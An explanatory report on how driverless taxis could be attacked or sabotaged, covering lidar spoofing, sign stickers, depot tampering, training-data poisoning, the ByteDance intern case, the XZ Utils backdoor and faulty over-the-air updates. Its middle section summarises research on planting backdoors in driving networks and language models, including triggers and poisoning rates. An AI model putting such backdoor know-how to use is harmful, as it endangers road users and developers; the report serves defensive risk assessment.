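The second lidar, the Hesai AT128, was harder to spoof because it checks a timing pattern in its own pulses. A modified attack still worked every time beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h, but the success rate fell to 50 per cent between 20 and 30 metres. At that range, the software found the pedestrian in only about half of the measurements even without an attack, so it is unclear how much the attack contributed.

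Sato and colleagues then attacked a small development vehicle running Autoware.ai, a popular open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. During an attack, while travelling at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the mock car. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar data and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

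The researchers showed that they could hide a pedestrian at 60 km/h and make an automated vehicle crash at walking pace, but only in separate tests. The *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), by the NIS Cooperation Group, through which member states cooperate on cybersecurity, does not make this clear. It describes the 60 km/h tests as using vehicles with popular automated driving systems, although a person was driving.

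The tests had other limits. The road was straight and flat, the attackers knew the sensor's height, the device could track only one lidar, and nobody tested a robotaxi. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road, though they say that their equipment is costly and that operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar. Their follow-up paper, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers detecting the attack.

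### Stickers on signs, tested on cars people can buy

Attacks on cameras have also worked less well on the road than in the laboratory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from leading US brands against published methods for hiding road signs with printed stickers, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when an attack built for one system was used on another. On the commercial cars, the overall rate was 6.67 per cent, and 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car had no effect.

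The other two combinations are a reason not to relax. Against certain functions of certain cars, an attack worked every time.

This is partly because the software in these cars, once it has recognised a stop sign, keeps the sign and its location in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker meant to hide the sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Wang and colleagues calculated that some attacks with success rates of 50 to 90 per cent by the old measure would drop to 6.6 per cent or less when they took this memory into account, even if the attacker knew the model in full.

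In a 2020 demonstration cited by the NIS Cooperation Group, researchers made a carmaker's autopilot stop suddenly in the road by inserting a fake road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. The autopilot was a driver-assistance feature, which a human driver supervises, so the demonstration is only indirect evidence about driverless taxis.

### Why fooling one sensor may not be enough

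Suppose a laser adds a fake wall to the lidar data while the cameras show an empty road. A car that brakes only when two kinds of sensor agree will ignore the wall, but one that brakes when any sensor detects an obstacle will stop. If the laser instead hides a real pedestrian from the lidar, the car that brakes on any detection will still stop because the cameras show the pedestrian, but the car that requires agreement could hit and kill them.

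No simple rule for combining sensor data defeats both attacks that hide real objects and attacks that create false ones. Since a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision, designers will probably accept some needless stops. A vehicle that combines several kinds of sensor should therefore be much better protected against hidden objects than against false ones. Real systems weight the sensors in more complicated ways, and the result depends on the weights. An earlier review, also titled *SoK* (2025), traces how lidar spoofing could make a vehicle miss an object and crash, but only where lidar dominates the combined result.

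Some attacks target the combination of sensors. Khan and colleagues describe physical objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together, and false lidar points placed to match the camera image. They argue that attackers now exploit the redundancy that should keep vehicles safe. Their own example attack, which combines an infrared laser with lidar spoofing, worked in a simulation. However, they found that most of the 48 studies attack a single kind of sensor and that there has been little real-world testing, so their argument is better evidence of a research gap than of a danger on the road.

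Sato and colleagues also call sensor fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense" and cite the vehicle they crashed as evidence. But they describe only lidar-based obstacle detection in that test, so it can't show what a taxi with working cameras and radar would have done.

### What physical access adds

A depot technician can tamper with a lidar directly while the car is parked and its panels are open, which is easier than hitting the sensor with a laser while the car is moving. The examples of tampering with driverless taxis in this section are scenarios rather than recorded incidents.

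Altered calibration may be the most troubling of these forms of sabotage. Khan and colleagues note that combining raw data from a lidar and a camera requires precise calibration. The software must know exactly where each sensor points. A sensor that is one degree out will misplace an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. The gap between a vehicle and its lane markings is typically less than a metre, according to *SLAMSpoof*. Comparing sensors might expose a roadside attack, which usually corrupts the data from only one of them, but bad calibration undermines that comparison.

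A substituted part could be a worn or counterfeit sensor that fits the connector but performs badly in rain, or a control unit with a hidden function. Such a control unit is more likely to come from a supplier than from a technician, because the technician would have to obtain one first.

A device connected to the vehicle's internal network could send false messages to the steering or brakes, even if the cameras and lidar agreed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) compares how hijacking the controls in this way and deceiving the camera affect a research vehicle. The NIS Cooperation Group considers control systems generally well protected, often with physical fail-safes, so connecting a device does not guarantee control of the car.

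Neglecting a repair, such as a cracked sensor cover, requires no equipment at all and leaves only a false entry in a log.

A technician could sabotage a taxi by setting its front lidar one degree out, having chosen an error small enough to pass the car's own checks. He could then record a perfect calibration and do the same to another car the next day. A tired technician who misread a display could cause the same error by accident, but an accidental error could be any size, so there is a fair chance that it would be large enough for the car to refuse to drive.

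The mistake could still affect more vehicles. If the workshop's calibration target has slipped on the wall, technicians who follow the procedure correctly will give every car the same error. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many vehicles fail together. A saboteur could cause it by moving the target, without touching a car.

### Batteries and chargers

The NIS Cooperation Group counts overheating the battery among its top risks, whether the attack comes through the vehicle or the charger. It cites 2017 research on compromised parts, such as a voltage regulator, in the electronics that manage a battery. Draining the battery too far could cause internal short circuits within minutes, and overcharging could wear out a new battery pack in less than a year. Either attack could start a fire.

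Public chargers are often poorly protected. The group reports that in a 2025 study of 235 fast-charging systems in four European countries, only 12 per cent, about 28, used Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for data in transit. The study didn't count attacks. Without TLS, someone with access to the connection may be able to read or alter the messages between car and charger. To set a car on fire, the attacker would also have to get past the limits in the vehicle's own battery electronics.

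A taxi fleet is more likely to have a charger stop working, and the group says cyberattacks have already disabled charging stations. If all the chargers at a depot depend on the same management system, one attack or one bad setting could leave every car there without power by morning.

### Are the safeguards for sensors adequate?

The NIS Cooperation Group's experts generally scored sensor risks lower than other risks. The group judged existing measures adequate, provided that the sensors are "sufficiently isolated from the vehicle's critical systems" and cannot change the vehicle's behaviour beyond their intended function. The measures it lists include a threat analysis that covers manipulated sensor data, and fallbacks such as restricted driving or a shutdown when a sensor is compromised.

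Isolation would stop an attacker who breaks into a sensor's electronics from reaching the brakes from there. It would not have protected the vehicle that hit the mock car, because that vehicle's lidar was working as designed, measuring incoming light and passing the result to the driving software. Nobody can isolate a sensor from driving decisions, because its purpose is to inform them. For the same reason, isolating a lidar's electronics would not make it any less dangerous if it were misaligned in a depot.

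The group partly acknowledges this. It attributes the harm in such experiments to errors in the processing and decision-making systems, and it covers them under that heading, where it lists deceiving the driving software as one of the top risks. It adds that nobody has yet recorded a direct attack on a vehicle's onboard AI, though experts consider one plausible. Someone who reads only the sensor section could easily conclude that spoofing is under control.

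The fallbacks, restricted driving and shutdowns, help only if the vehicle detects a problem with the sensor. A shutdown also leaves the vehicle stopped in the road, which is all the man with the cones in Denver was trying to achieve.

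## How can driving software be sabotaged during training and development?

A harmful change made during development can reach every car that later runs the software, whereas a roadside laser deceives one car at a time, and only while that car is in range.

People write ordinary driving software as code that others can read, but engineers train the neural network in perception software instead of writing out its rules. They give it a very large number of recorded scenes with the correct answers, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match. Someone who changes the scenes or the answers can therefore change how a car drives without writing any code.

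### From a test drive to a released version

Developers organise this work differently, but most follow the steps in the table. The examples of sabotage and error are hypothetical scenarios.

| Step | Who has access | What a saboteur could do | What an honest mistake could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collecting driving data** | Test drivers, technicians, data engineers, companies that sell recordings | Delete most of the scenes that show wheelchair users | A dirty lens spoils a month of recordings from one city |
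| **Labelling** | Labellers, who often work for contractors, and their supervisors | Label people who carry a certain object as background | Vague instructions lead everyone to label a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist |
| **Training** | Machine-learning engineers, researchers, interns, administrators of the computers | Alter the training code, or swap the finished weights for another file | A bug leaves out every scene recorded at night |
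| **Simulation** | Test engineers | Remove the one test that the altered software would fail | The simulated children never run |
| **Code review** | Software engineers, outside maintainers of open-source code | Hide an unsafe condition in a long and dull change | A tired reviewer approves a change without understanding it |
| **Build** | Administrators of the servers that turn code and weights into an installable package | Replace a component after the review | The package includes an old, faulty library |
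| **Release** | Release managers, safety staff | Approve a version that failed its tests | Somebody picks the wrong version from a list |

A single labeller can do little damage, because each sees only a fraction of the data and a developer can give the same image to two people and compare their answers. Vague instructions may do more harm than a hostile labeller, because everyone follows them. The labellers' answers then agree, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error and it enters the whole dataset.

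Missing data is hard to attribute to anyone, because a dataset with too few scenes of wheelchair users looks the same whether someone deleted scenes or nobody recorded them. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, trace some weaknesses of neural networks to biased data, insufficient training and poor labelling, and note that better data can often fix these weaknesses. But someone has to notice the gap first, and the test data may well have the same gap if it comes from the same recordings.

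Sabotage is harder to detect when one engineer controls both the training data and the simulation tests, because that engineer can introduce a fault and delete the scenario that would reveal it. An engineer who can alter only the training data depends on the tests missing the damage.

Code review covers only part of a vehicle's software. The NIS Cooperation Group cites an estimate that this software doubled from 100 million to 200 million lines between 2015 and 2020. Nobody rereads all of it for each release, so reviewers look at what has changed. They can't review a neural network this way, because its weights are a huge file of numbers, with no line of code that makes the car ignore a pedestrian. Engineers have to rely instead on tests and on records of where the data and weights came from.

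### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the network learns something its developer did not intend. The crude version makes the network worse at everything, for example by randomly mislabeling thousands of images. This wastes time and money, but ordinary tests should catch it before the software reaches a car.

A backdoor is more dangerous because the network behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. To create one, an attacker picks a trigger, such as a small yellow sticker, adds it to some of the training images of stop signs and labels those images as speed limit signs. The network still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, because most of the images are labelled correctly, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. It passes the developer's tests because the test images contain no stickers.

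In tests by Wang and colleagues, carmakers' systems mostly ignored stickers placed on signs. Those stickers had to exploit a weakness in an honestly trained network. An attacker who plants a backdoor has taught the network to respond to a trigger, so the trigger can be a common object that nobody would suspect.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the stop sign attack in *BadNets*. They also found that after they retrained the network for a different task, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. A developer who starts from someone else's network, as many do to save money, may therefore inherit its backdoor.

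More recently, researchers have attacked vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Some developers want to use these models to interpret traffic scenes or propose manoeuvres. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), Ni, Ye and colleagues used a red balloon as one of their triggers. When the images showed a pedestrian holding the balloon, the altered model produced an instruction to accelerate suddenly 92 per cent of the time. They tested the model on images and did not have it drive a car.

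*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to slow a model's replies rather than make them wrong. The researchers added faint reflections, like those in glass or water, to some of the images in DriveLM, a dataset of driving scenes with questions and answers. They then put long, irrelevant passages before the correct answers to questions about those images. Two models trained on this data performed normally on clean images but took much longer to reply when a reflection appeared.

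A late answer can be as bad as a wrong one if the car needs it to brake. But this test also used a dataset, and the delay would endanger a taxi only if its driving software waited for the text. If a developer ran the slow model alongside a faster system that handles emergencies, the backdoor might do little more than make the car drive hesitantly.

Some of the best evidence on how much training data an attacker must alter comes from language models rather than driving software. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. For the largest, this was about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Teaching driving software to make a dangerous manoeuvre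 reliably when it sees a real object, in changing light and from different angles, is probably harder. Even so, a developer can't assume that a small number of poisoned examples will have no effect in a huge dataset.

### Is poisoning really easy?

Pavlitska and colleagues carried out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the automotive procedure that rates the impact and feasibility of an attack, for camera-based perception. In one scenario, an attacker uploads manipulated images to a training dataset so that the network misbehaves in specific contexts. They rate the feasibility of this attack as high, citing "easy injection", and the resulting risk as high. They rate the feasibility of using a sticker to make a vehicle look like empty road as only medium, because the attacker has to be physically close.

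The rating is an expert judgement with no experiment to support it. The paper also leaves the training pipeline out of its list of relevant assets, on the grounds that the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect it. Yet how easily an attacker can upload an image depends almost entirely on that pipeline. "Easy" may be a fair rating for a network trained on pictures from the public internet, but if a taxi operator records its own data and controls who can add to it, an outsider would first have to break in or recruit an insider.

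An attacker outside the company faces further obstacles. The developer may never select the poisoned images for training, or may discard them later. The trigger has to work when captured by the cars' own cameras, and unless it is something common, someone must bring it to the right place. If the car also uses lidar, misreading the camera image may not be enough to cause a crash.

Some of these obstacles disappear for an insider, who may know which data the next version will use and be able to test the trigger on the real model. They are also weaker in an end-to-end system, where a single network turns sensor data into a driving path or into steering and braking commands. Pavlitska and colleagues assume a more traditional design, in which perception passes a list of objects to a separate planner that can reject an absurd object, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. In an end-to-end system,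 engineers have to add such checks because there may be no list of objects to inspect.

One proposed countermeasure is to monitor the integrity of the dataset. If a developer records who added each image and can detect later changes, a saboteur who tampers with the dataset leaves a record. This works less well for images that were already poisoned when they arrived, because their records will contain no sign of tampering.

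### The intern at ByteDance

The best-documented accusation of sabotage during AI training comes from outside the car industry. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with the training of its models. Rumours on Chinese social media alleged up to $10 million in damage and described the intern sitting through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless" (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance said that claims involving more than 8,000 graphics processors (the chips used for training) and losses above $10 million were greatly exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026).

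The company then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance claimed that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. The company also said the tampering had affected one research project but no official projects or other business. A lawsuit against an intern for such a large sum was unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

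The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected its claim for 8 million and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian must also forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages.

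Nobody now disputes that Tian interfered. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs. He said that complaints to a manager had changed nothing, so he decided to deal with it himself. He used GPT to help write a program that made the other intern's jobs stop or hang. He says he did this by hand about five times over roughly ten days, and denies that he wanted the computing power for himself.

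Some of his former colleagues give a very different account in a document examined by 凤凰网科技 that names three witnesses. They say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, first an image-generation project that used at most 100 processors and then Goku, a much larger video-generation project. Training went wrong intermittently between May and July, so the team could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was to blame. They reran jobs on different machines and searched the logs, but even when a run succeeded, they didn't know whether they had fixed anything.

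On 30 July, according to the document, a team member happened to find altered code on one machine, in the part of a standard library that feeds data to the model during training. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found many files in Tian's personal directory that appeared to be designed to disrupt training. The witnesses say he had joined the meetings where the team tried to find the cause.

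They also accuse him of passing off a publicly available image model as his own project's work when colleagues tried it. 凤凰网科技 confirmed from public profiles that two of the three witnesses were joint first authors of the Goku project, which supports the document's authenticity but not each of its claims. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations. It is firmly established only that an intern deliberately stopped or disrupted a colleague's training jobs and that a court held he had broken his contract.

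### What carries over to a driving model

Developers of driving software also train large networks on shared computers, and their researchers and interns need broad access to them. Someone who alters a library on a shared machine can affect every job on it without touching the project's own code or data. A colleague who reviews only the project's code would miss the change. Whatever one makes of Tian's explanation, the grievance would be familiar to the CERT researchers. But he was a current member of staff, so closing the accounts of people who leave would have made no difference.

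Sabotage of driving software would probably also cause months of confusion, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons and sabotage can be mistaken for one of those failures. If the witnesses are right about the debugging meetings, a saboteur could also steer colleagues towards the wrong explanation.

None of the accounts of the ByteDance case describes a backdoor or a harmful product. The interference allegedly stopped, slowed or spoiled training, which at a robotaxi company would delay the next release and waste expensive computing time. A network damaged in this way would still face simulation and road tests, which would reveal its poor driving. Someone who wanted a car to misbehave in traffic would need the network to train successfully, do well in tests and show the fault only later. The case shows that people inside an AI team do interfere with training, but it provides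 no evidence that they can get a hidden behaviour past a driving developer's tests.

### A hostile maintainer

Much of the software in a car or on a company's servers comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use for free. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. A carmaker may depend on a library without employing its maintainer or even knowing who that is.

XZ Utils, a set of data compression programs included in many Linux systems, had one overworked maintainer. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. Other accounts, which now look like part of the same plan, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained his trust and the right to publish new versions. In early 2024 two of those versions contained a backdoor that could let anyone with a particular secret key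 run commands on certain servers through their remote login service.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then, the affected versions were mostly in test and development editions of Linux. If the backdoor had been a little faster, it might have spread to many servers.

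Jia Tan was an insider by the definition used here, because the project had given that person or group legitimate access. But Jia Tan gained that access through deception and was probably hostile from the start. An employer watching for signs such as anger after a demotion would have missed the threat, because Jia Tan seemed patient and helpful.

Reading the public code would not have been enough either, because part of the backdoor was inside files that looked like test data, and a script that activated it was in the packages Jia Tan released but not in the public source code. A company that built the library from the public code and compared the result with the official package might have noticed the difference. Most users had no reason to do so, because the package came from the right person and carried a valid signature.

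The NIS Cooperation Group lists a similar attack on vehicles among its top risks. In this scenario, RS_98, an attacker puts a backdoor in an open-source library that many automotive operating systems use. The group concludes that existing EU vehicle approval rules address this risk if companies apply them adequately, because their cybersecurity and software update requirements also cover open-source code. Carmakers usually have no contract that lets them audit volunteer developers, but the group says technical checks can make up for this.

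That seems too confident about an attacker as patient and as trusted as Jia Tan. But the XZ Utils backdoor targeted servers, so it is not evidence that someone has done this to cars. At a taxi company, the systems more obviously at risk would have been the back end and the build servers, and an attacker would still have had to get from there to the driving software. An honest mistake in a shared library can spread just as widely. In 2014, a programming error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let strangers read data from the memory of many web servers.

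### A car trained to misbehave abroad

In scenario RS_51, the NIS Cooperation Group imagines a hostile state that alters an automated driving system during training so that it behaves unexpectedly "in specific situations abroad". The car might dangerously misread the road, or act as a weapon at a certain moment or after a command. A state that could compel a manufacturer or supplier under its jurisdiction to make the change would not need to break in.

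The group doesn't describe how this would be done, but a backdoor is the obvious method. The trigger could be a road sign used only in Europe. The cars would then drive normally in any test that lacked the sign and in the state's own country, where drivers and regulators would have no reason to complain.

Experts from the member states rated this scenario's impact "critical" and its likelihood "medium", the highest combination of any of the 107 risks. Nobody has recorded a direct attack on onboard AI, but the group's experts consider one plausible. The group adds that such an attack would be hard to prove or attribute because the systems are so complex.

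The absence of recorded attacks is only weak reassurance, because there are still few driverless cars and a crash caused by a backdoor might look like an ordinary perception error. But the lack of recorded attacks isn't evidence of sabotage either. If it were treated as a sign of a well-hidden attack, no amount of safe driving could reduce the concern.

The case that such sabotage is plausible has to rest on other evidence. Experiments show that backdoors work in the relevant kinds of networks, at least on datasets. A supplier has all the access it needs, and some governments can pressure companies heavily. The group says that manufacturers normally have good reason to make their systems work properly, since failures would bring lawsuits and lose them customers, but that coercion can override these incentives.

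The scenario is weakest on why a state would choose to attack through training. A state that controls a manufacturer could order it to send a harmful update or use a remote stop function, and either would be easier to aim and time. A backdoor has to survive every retraining and work in foreign weather, on roads where the state can't easily test it. Its main advantage is deniability, which might matter for a single assassination or a few mysterious crashes but would hardly matter for an attack on a whole fleet during a war. RS_51 is therefore possible, but a "medium" likelihood seems too high for this method, and the group publishes no calculation to support it.

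The scenario is also easy to overlook in the group's conclusions. There the group mentions suppliers who are pressured to change a vehicle's AI, but labels this risk RS_50, the number for attacks that use adversarial techniques such as stickers on signs. It also lists RS_50 among the risks that existing rules address. This is probably a mistake, since elsewhere the group says that current measures do not deal adequately with coerced suppliers.

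An innocent version of RS_51 is much easier to believe. A network trained mostly on one country's roads may misread another country's signs, lane markings or trams without anyone intending it. To tell such an accident from sabotage, investigators would need the training data and a record of who changed it, and the supplier under suspicion would hold both.

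## What could a bad update or remote command do to a fleet?

The quickest way to get new driving software into cars is an over-the-air (OTA) update. The same wireless link often carries remote commands, such as unlocking the doors or blocking the starter. An update changes the car's software and usually requires the car to be parked during installation, while a command uses a function the car already has, so it can take effect within seconds. Either can reach a whole fleet in a day. Manufacturers are reluctant to give up the link because they also use it to repair faults.

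### How an update gets into a car

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to send a new braking program to 1,000 cars. Its build server packs the reviewed code and the trained network into one file, called an image. If someone tampered with the code or the training earlier, the image includes those changes. Engineers test the image in simulation and on a few cars, and a release manager approves it for particular models and hardware versions.

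To sign the image, the company first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then signs the hash with a private key, a secret code that it should keep on a well-protected device. Every car stores the matching public key, which it can use to check a signature but not to produce one.

Next, the company copies the image to its download servers, and the back end sends each car instructions for which image to download. The car downloads it, calculates the hash itself and checks the signature. It should also check that the image suits its hardware and is newer than the software it already has. Otherwise an attacker could send an old version that the company signed before anyone knew about a weakness in it.

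Many onboard computers have two storage areas for software, so the new version goes into the spare one and the old version stays intact. The car restarts with the new version and runs self-tests. If they fail, it returns to the old version, which engineers call a rollback. This works well against an update that won't start, but it is little help against one that starts normally and brakes half a second late, because self-tests in a parked car are unlikely to reveal the delay.

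### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the company's private key signed that exact file. Someone without the key therefore can't alter the file on its way to the car or substitute another. But the signature would be just as valid if the signer had picked the wrong file, had never opened it, or had written malicious code into it.

EU approval rules require manufacturers to sign their updates, track versions and provide for rollback. The NIS Cooperation Group thinks that such measures, properly applied, should deal with the risks to the back end. But it concludes that the existing measures do not adequately cover a deliberately malicious update, because the manufacturer itself checks what its updates contain.

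A single signing key is also a weak point, because an outsider might steal it.

### Uptane, a design that expects stolen keys

In 2017, researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute released Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates. They assumed that attackers would eventually steal some of a company's keys, so they split the approval of an update among several keys, each with limited uses.

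Uptane has two separate stores of signed information. The image repository lists every image that the company has approved, with its hash. This list changes only when there is a new image, so staff can keep the repository's most important keys offline, for example in a safe. The director repository specifies which image each control unit in each car should install. It has to respond to cars at all hours, so its keys are on a networked computer, where they are easier to steal. The car's main update computer installs an image only if the information about it matches in both repositories.

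Each repository divides its signing among four roles:

- **Targets** signs the list of images.
- **Snapshot** records which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine an old one with a new one.
- **Timestamp** signs frequently, so that a car can tell when its information is out of date.
- **Root** states which keys are valid for the other roles and can replace a stolen one. A company can require several people's keys for this.

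| What the attacker has stolen | What the attacker could do | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **The director's keys** | Withhold a repair, or assign approved images that don't work well together | A car that checks both repositories rejects an image that the company never approved |
| **The image repository's keys** | Add a malicious image to the approved list | No car installs it unless the director assigns it |
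| **A timestamp key only** | Help to pass off old information as current, so that cars miss a repair | The key can't approve a new image |
| **The signing keys of both repositories** | Send malicious software to the fleet | Very little, until the company uses its root keys to replace the stolen ones |

Some small control units lack the computing power for the full check, so they check only the director's signature and rely on the main update computer for the rest. An attacker who had the director's keys and had also broken into that computer could install malicious software on those units.

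Uptane helps against insiders only if the company gives its two sets of keys to different people. A release manager who can use both sets has the same power as a thief who stole both, and in a small company one team may well hold both. Someone who controls only the director could still withhold a repair from certain cars, or assign an approved image to cars it doesn't suit. A developer who hides malicious code in the software before anyone signs it needs no keys, because honest colleagues will approve and send the image. Uptane doesn't protect against an attack by the manufacturer, and it doesn't cover remote commands, because they change no software.

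### Rivian: the right tests on the wrong file

On 13 November 2023, the US carmaker Rivian released a software update to its electric pickups and SUVs. Within two hours it realised that the update was disrupting the infotainment system, which runs the central screen, and cancelled the release. By then, owners had installed the update on 1,463 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), which Rivian filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

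The vehicles could still drive, but the driver might be unable to use the defroster, so the windscreen could mist up or freeze over. Rivian knew of no crashes or injuries. It released a corrected version on 15 November and had repaired every affected vehicle by 19 November.

Wassym Bensaid, Rivian's head of software, explained the cause to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. The company had tested the correct version for over a month on at least 1,000 vehicles. At the last step, someone selected the wrong link and sent out a different build with the wrong certificate (a file that helps a computer check where software comes from). Rivian had tried this build on at least two developers' vehicles, which the bad certificate didn't affect. On customers' vehicles, the update hung before finishing.

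If the certificate stopped the installation, the check came too late, after the update had disabled part of the system. A car should finish checking an update before it overwrites anything.

In the first reports, some owners said their vehicles were dead, while others said the instrument display and camera still worked. Bensaid credited the remote repair to backup systems that the bad update had left running. A saboteur who knew the design would try to disable those systems too, and then every vehicle might need a visit from a technician.

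### Jeep: loss of power on the road

On 10 October 2025, Stellantis sent out an update for its Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrid. Some owners then reported a sudden loss of power while driving, and others needed a tow, according to Electrek. Several dealers didn't know about the update.

According to the manufacturer's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the update could disrupt communication between the telematics module, which connects the vehicle to the mobile network, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor might then reset while the vehicle was moving and cut the power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, all of which had the faulty software, though not all of them necessarily lost power.

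Stellantis reacted much more slowly than Rivian. Its earliest customer and service records that may relate to the problem date from 10 October, but its safety staff didn't open an investigation until 14 October. That day NHTSA phoned about more than 200 complaints it had received, and the Canadian regulator reported seven more. As of 15 October the company knew of no crashes or injuries, and on 16 October it decided there was a safety defect. It stopped the power losses by changing what it called a "backend policy", but it was still working on the final repair when it filed the report on 17 October.

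The temporary repair suggests that a setting on the company's servers could affect whether a vehicle kept its power. The repair let Stellantis help thousands of drivers quickly, but it also suggests that anyone who can change such settings deserves as much scrutiny as the people who release software. The NIS Cooperation Group's scenario of a malicious update, RS_82, includes false configurations for this or a similar reason.

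Rivian's owners chose when to install the update, so many still had the old version when the company cancelled it. A robotaxi operator could install an update on every car overnight, and no owner would be there to put it off. (A careful operator would send it to a few cars first.)

A Jeep driver who loses power can look for a gap in traffic and coast to the side of the road, but a driverless car would have to do this itself. If hundreds of cars lost power in the same hour, they would all need help at once from a small team of remote assistance agents. Unlike Stellantis, which did not choose when its vehicles failed, a saboteur could time the failure for the evening rush.

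Both cases were accidents, so they are not evidence of how often anyone sends a malicious update. They do show that a harmful update can get through a large manufacturer's release process even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewers.

### Commands from the manufacturer

Many manufacturers can immobilise a car remotely, usually as part of a service for recovering stolen vehicles. The NIS Cooperation Group lists examples from Stellantis, Ford, Volvo, Nissan and BMW. It says that service agreements normally mention the function, and that the manufacturer may use it only with a clear legal basis, the owner's consent and the cooperation of the local authorities.

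Some of these functions take effect only when the car is stationary. Nissan's prevents the car from starting, and Stellantis's disables the engine once the car has stopped. This limit is sensible for a stolen private car, which the thief will eventually park. But a driverless taxi stops at red lights, so a similar command could leave it stuck at a junction.

The clearest recorded use of a remote command to disable vehicles comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled stolen machines, according to the NIS Cooperation Group, which cites a CNN report about $5 million worth of farm vehicles that Russians had taken. The manufacturer could have disabled the machines just as easily while their owners still had them.

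### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, took two electric buses into a disused mine to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter wanted to find out whether anyone could use the buses for surveillance or interfere with them remotely.

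Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could "in theory" stop its bus or make it inoperable. The manufacturer had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply, over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. The cameras were not connected to the internet. The VDL bus that Ruter tested couldn't receive over-the-air updates.

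Ruter does not report that its testers stopped a bus through this link, or that anyone could steer one. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* points out that Ruter also gave no evidence that Yutong had tried to control a bus. The VDL bus, unlike the Yutong, had no OTA updates, so the test can't show that Chinese buses are less secure than equally modern European ones. Ruter stressed that its findings applied to connected vehicles in general, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*.

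Later accounts have sometimes changed the finding. The NIS Cooperation Group describes an "undisclosed functionality" that lets the manufacturer stop the bus, which sounds like a hidden switch, whereas Ruter describes a link for updates and diagnostics that someone could misuse. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) errs in the other direction. It takes Ruter's statement that the bus's systems were barely integrated to mean that they were not well concealed, whereas a deliberate back door would be. Ruter seems to have meant only that the systems have few connections to one another, which makes the bus easy to isolate.

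Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect only comfort, the interface and diagnostics.

The two accounts do not conflict about steering and brakes, but they are hard to reconcile about power. If the mobile link reaches the system that controls the battery and power supply, as Ruter found, someone might be able to stop the bus without any connection to the motor itself. The Jeep recall shows that such an indirect effect is possible in a production vehicle, because faulty software in the Jeep's telematics module could cut the power. The recall does not show that Yutong's design has the same weakness, but it is a good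 reason to want a test result as well as the manufacturer's word. Sending a command to the bus and seeing whether it stops would largely settle the matter.

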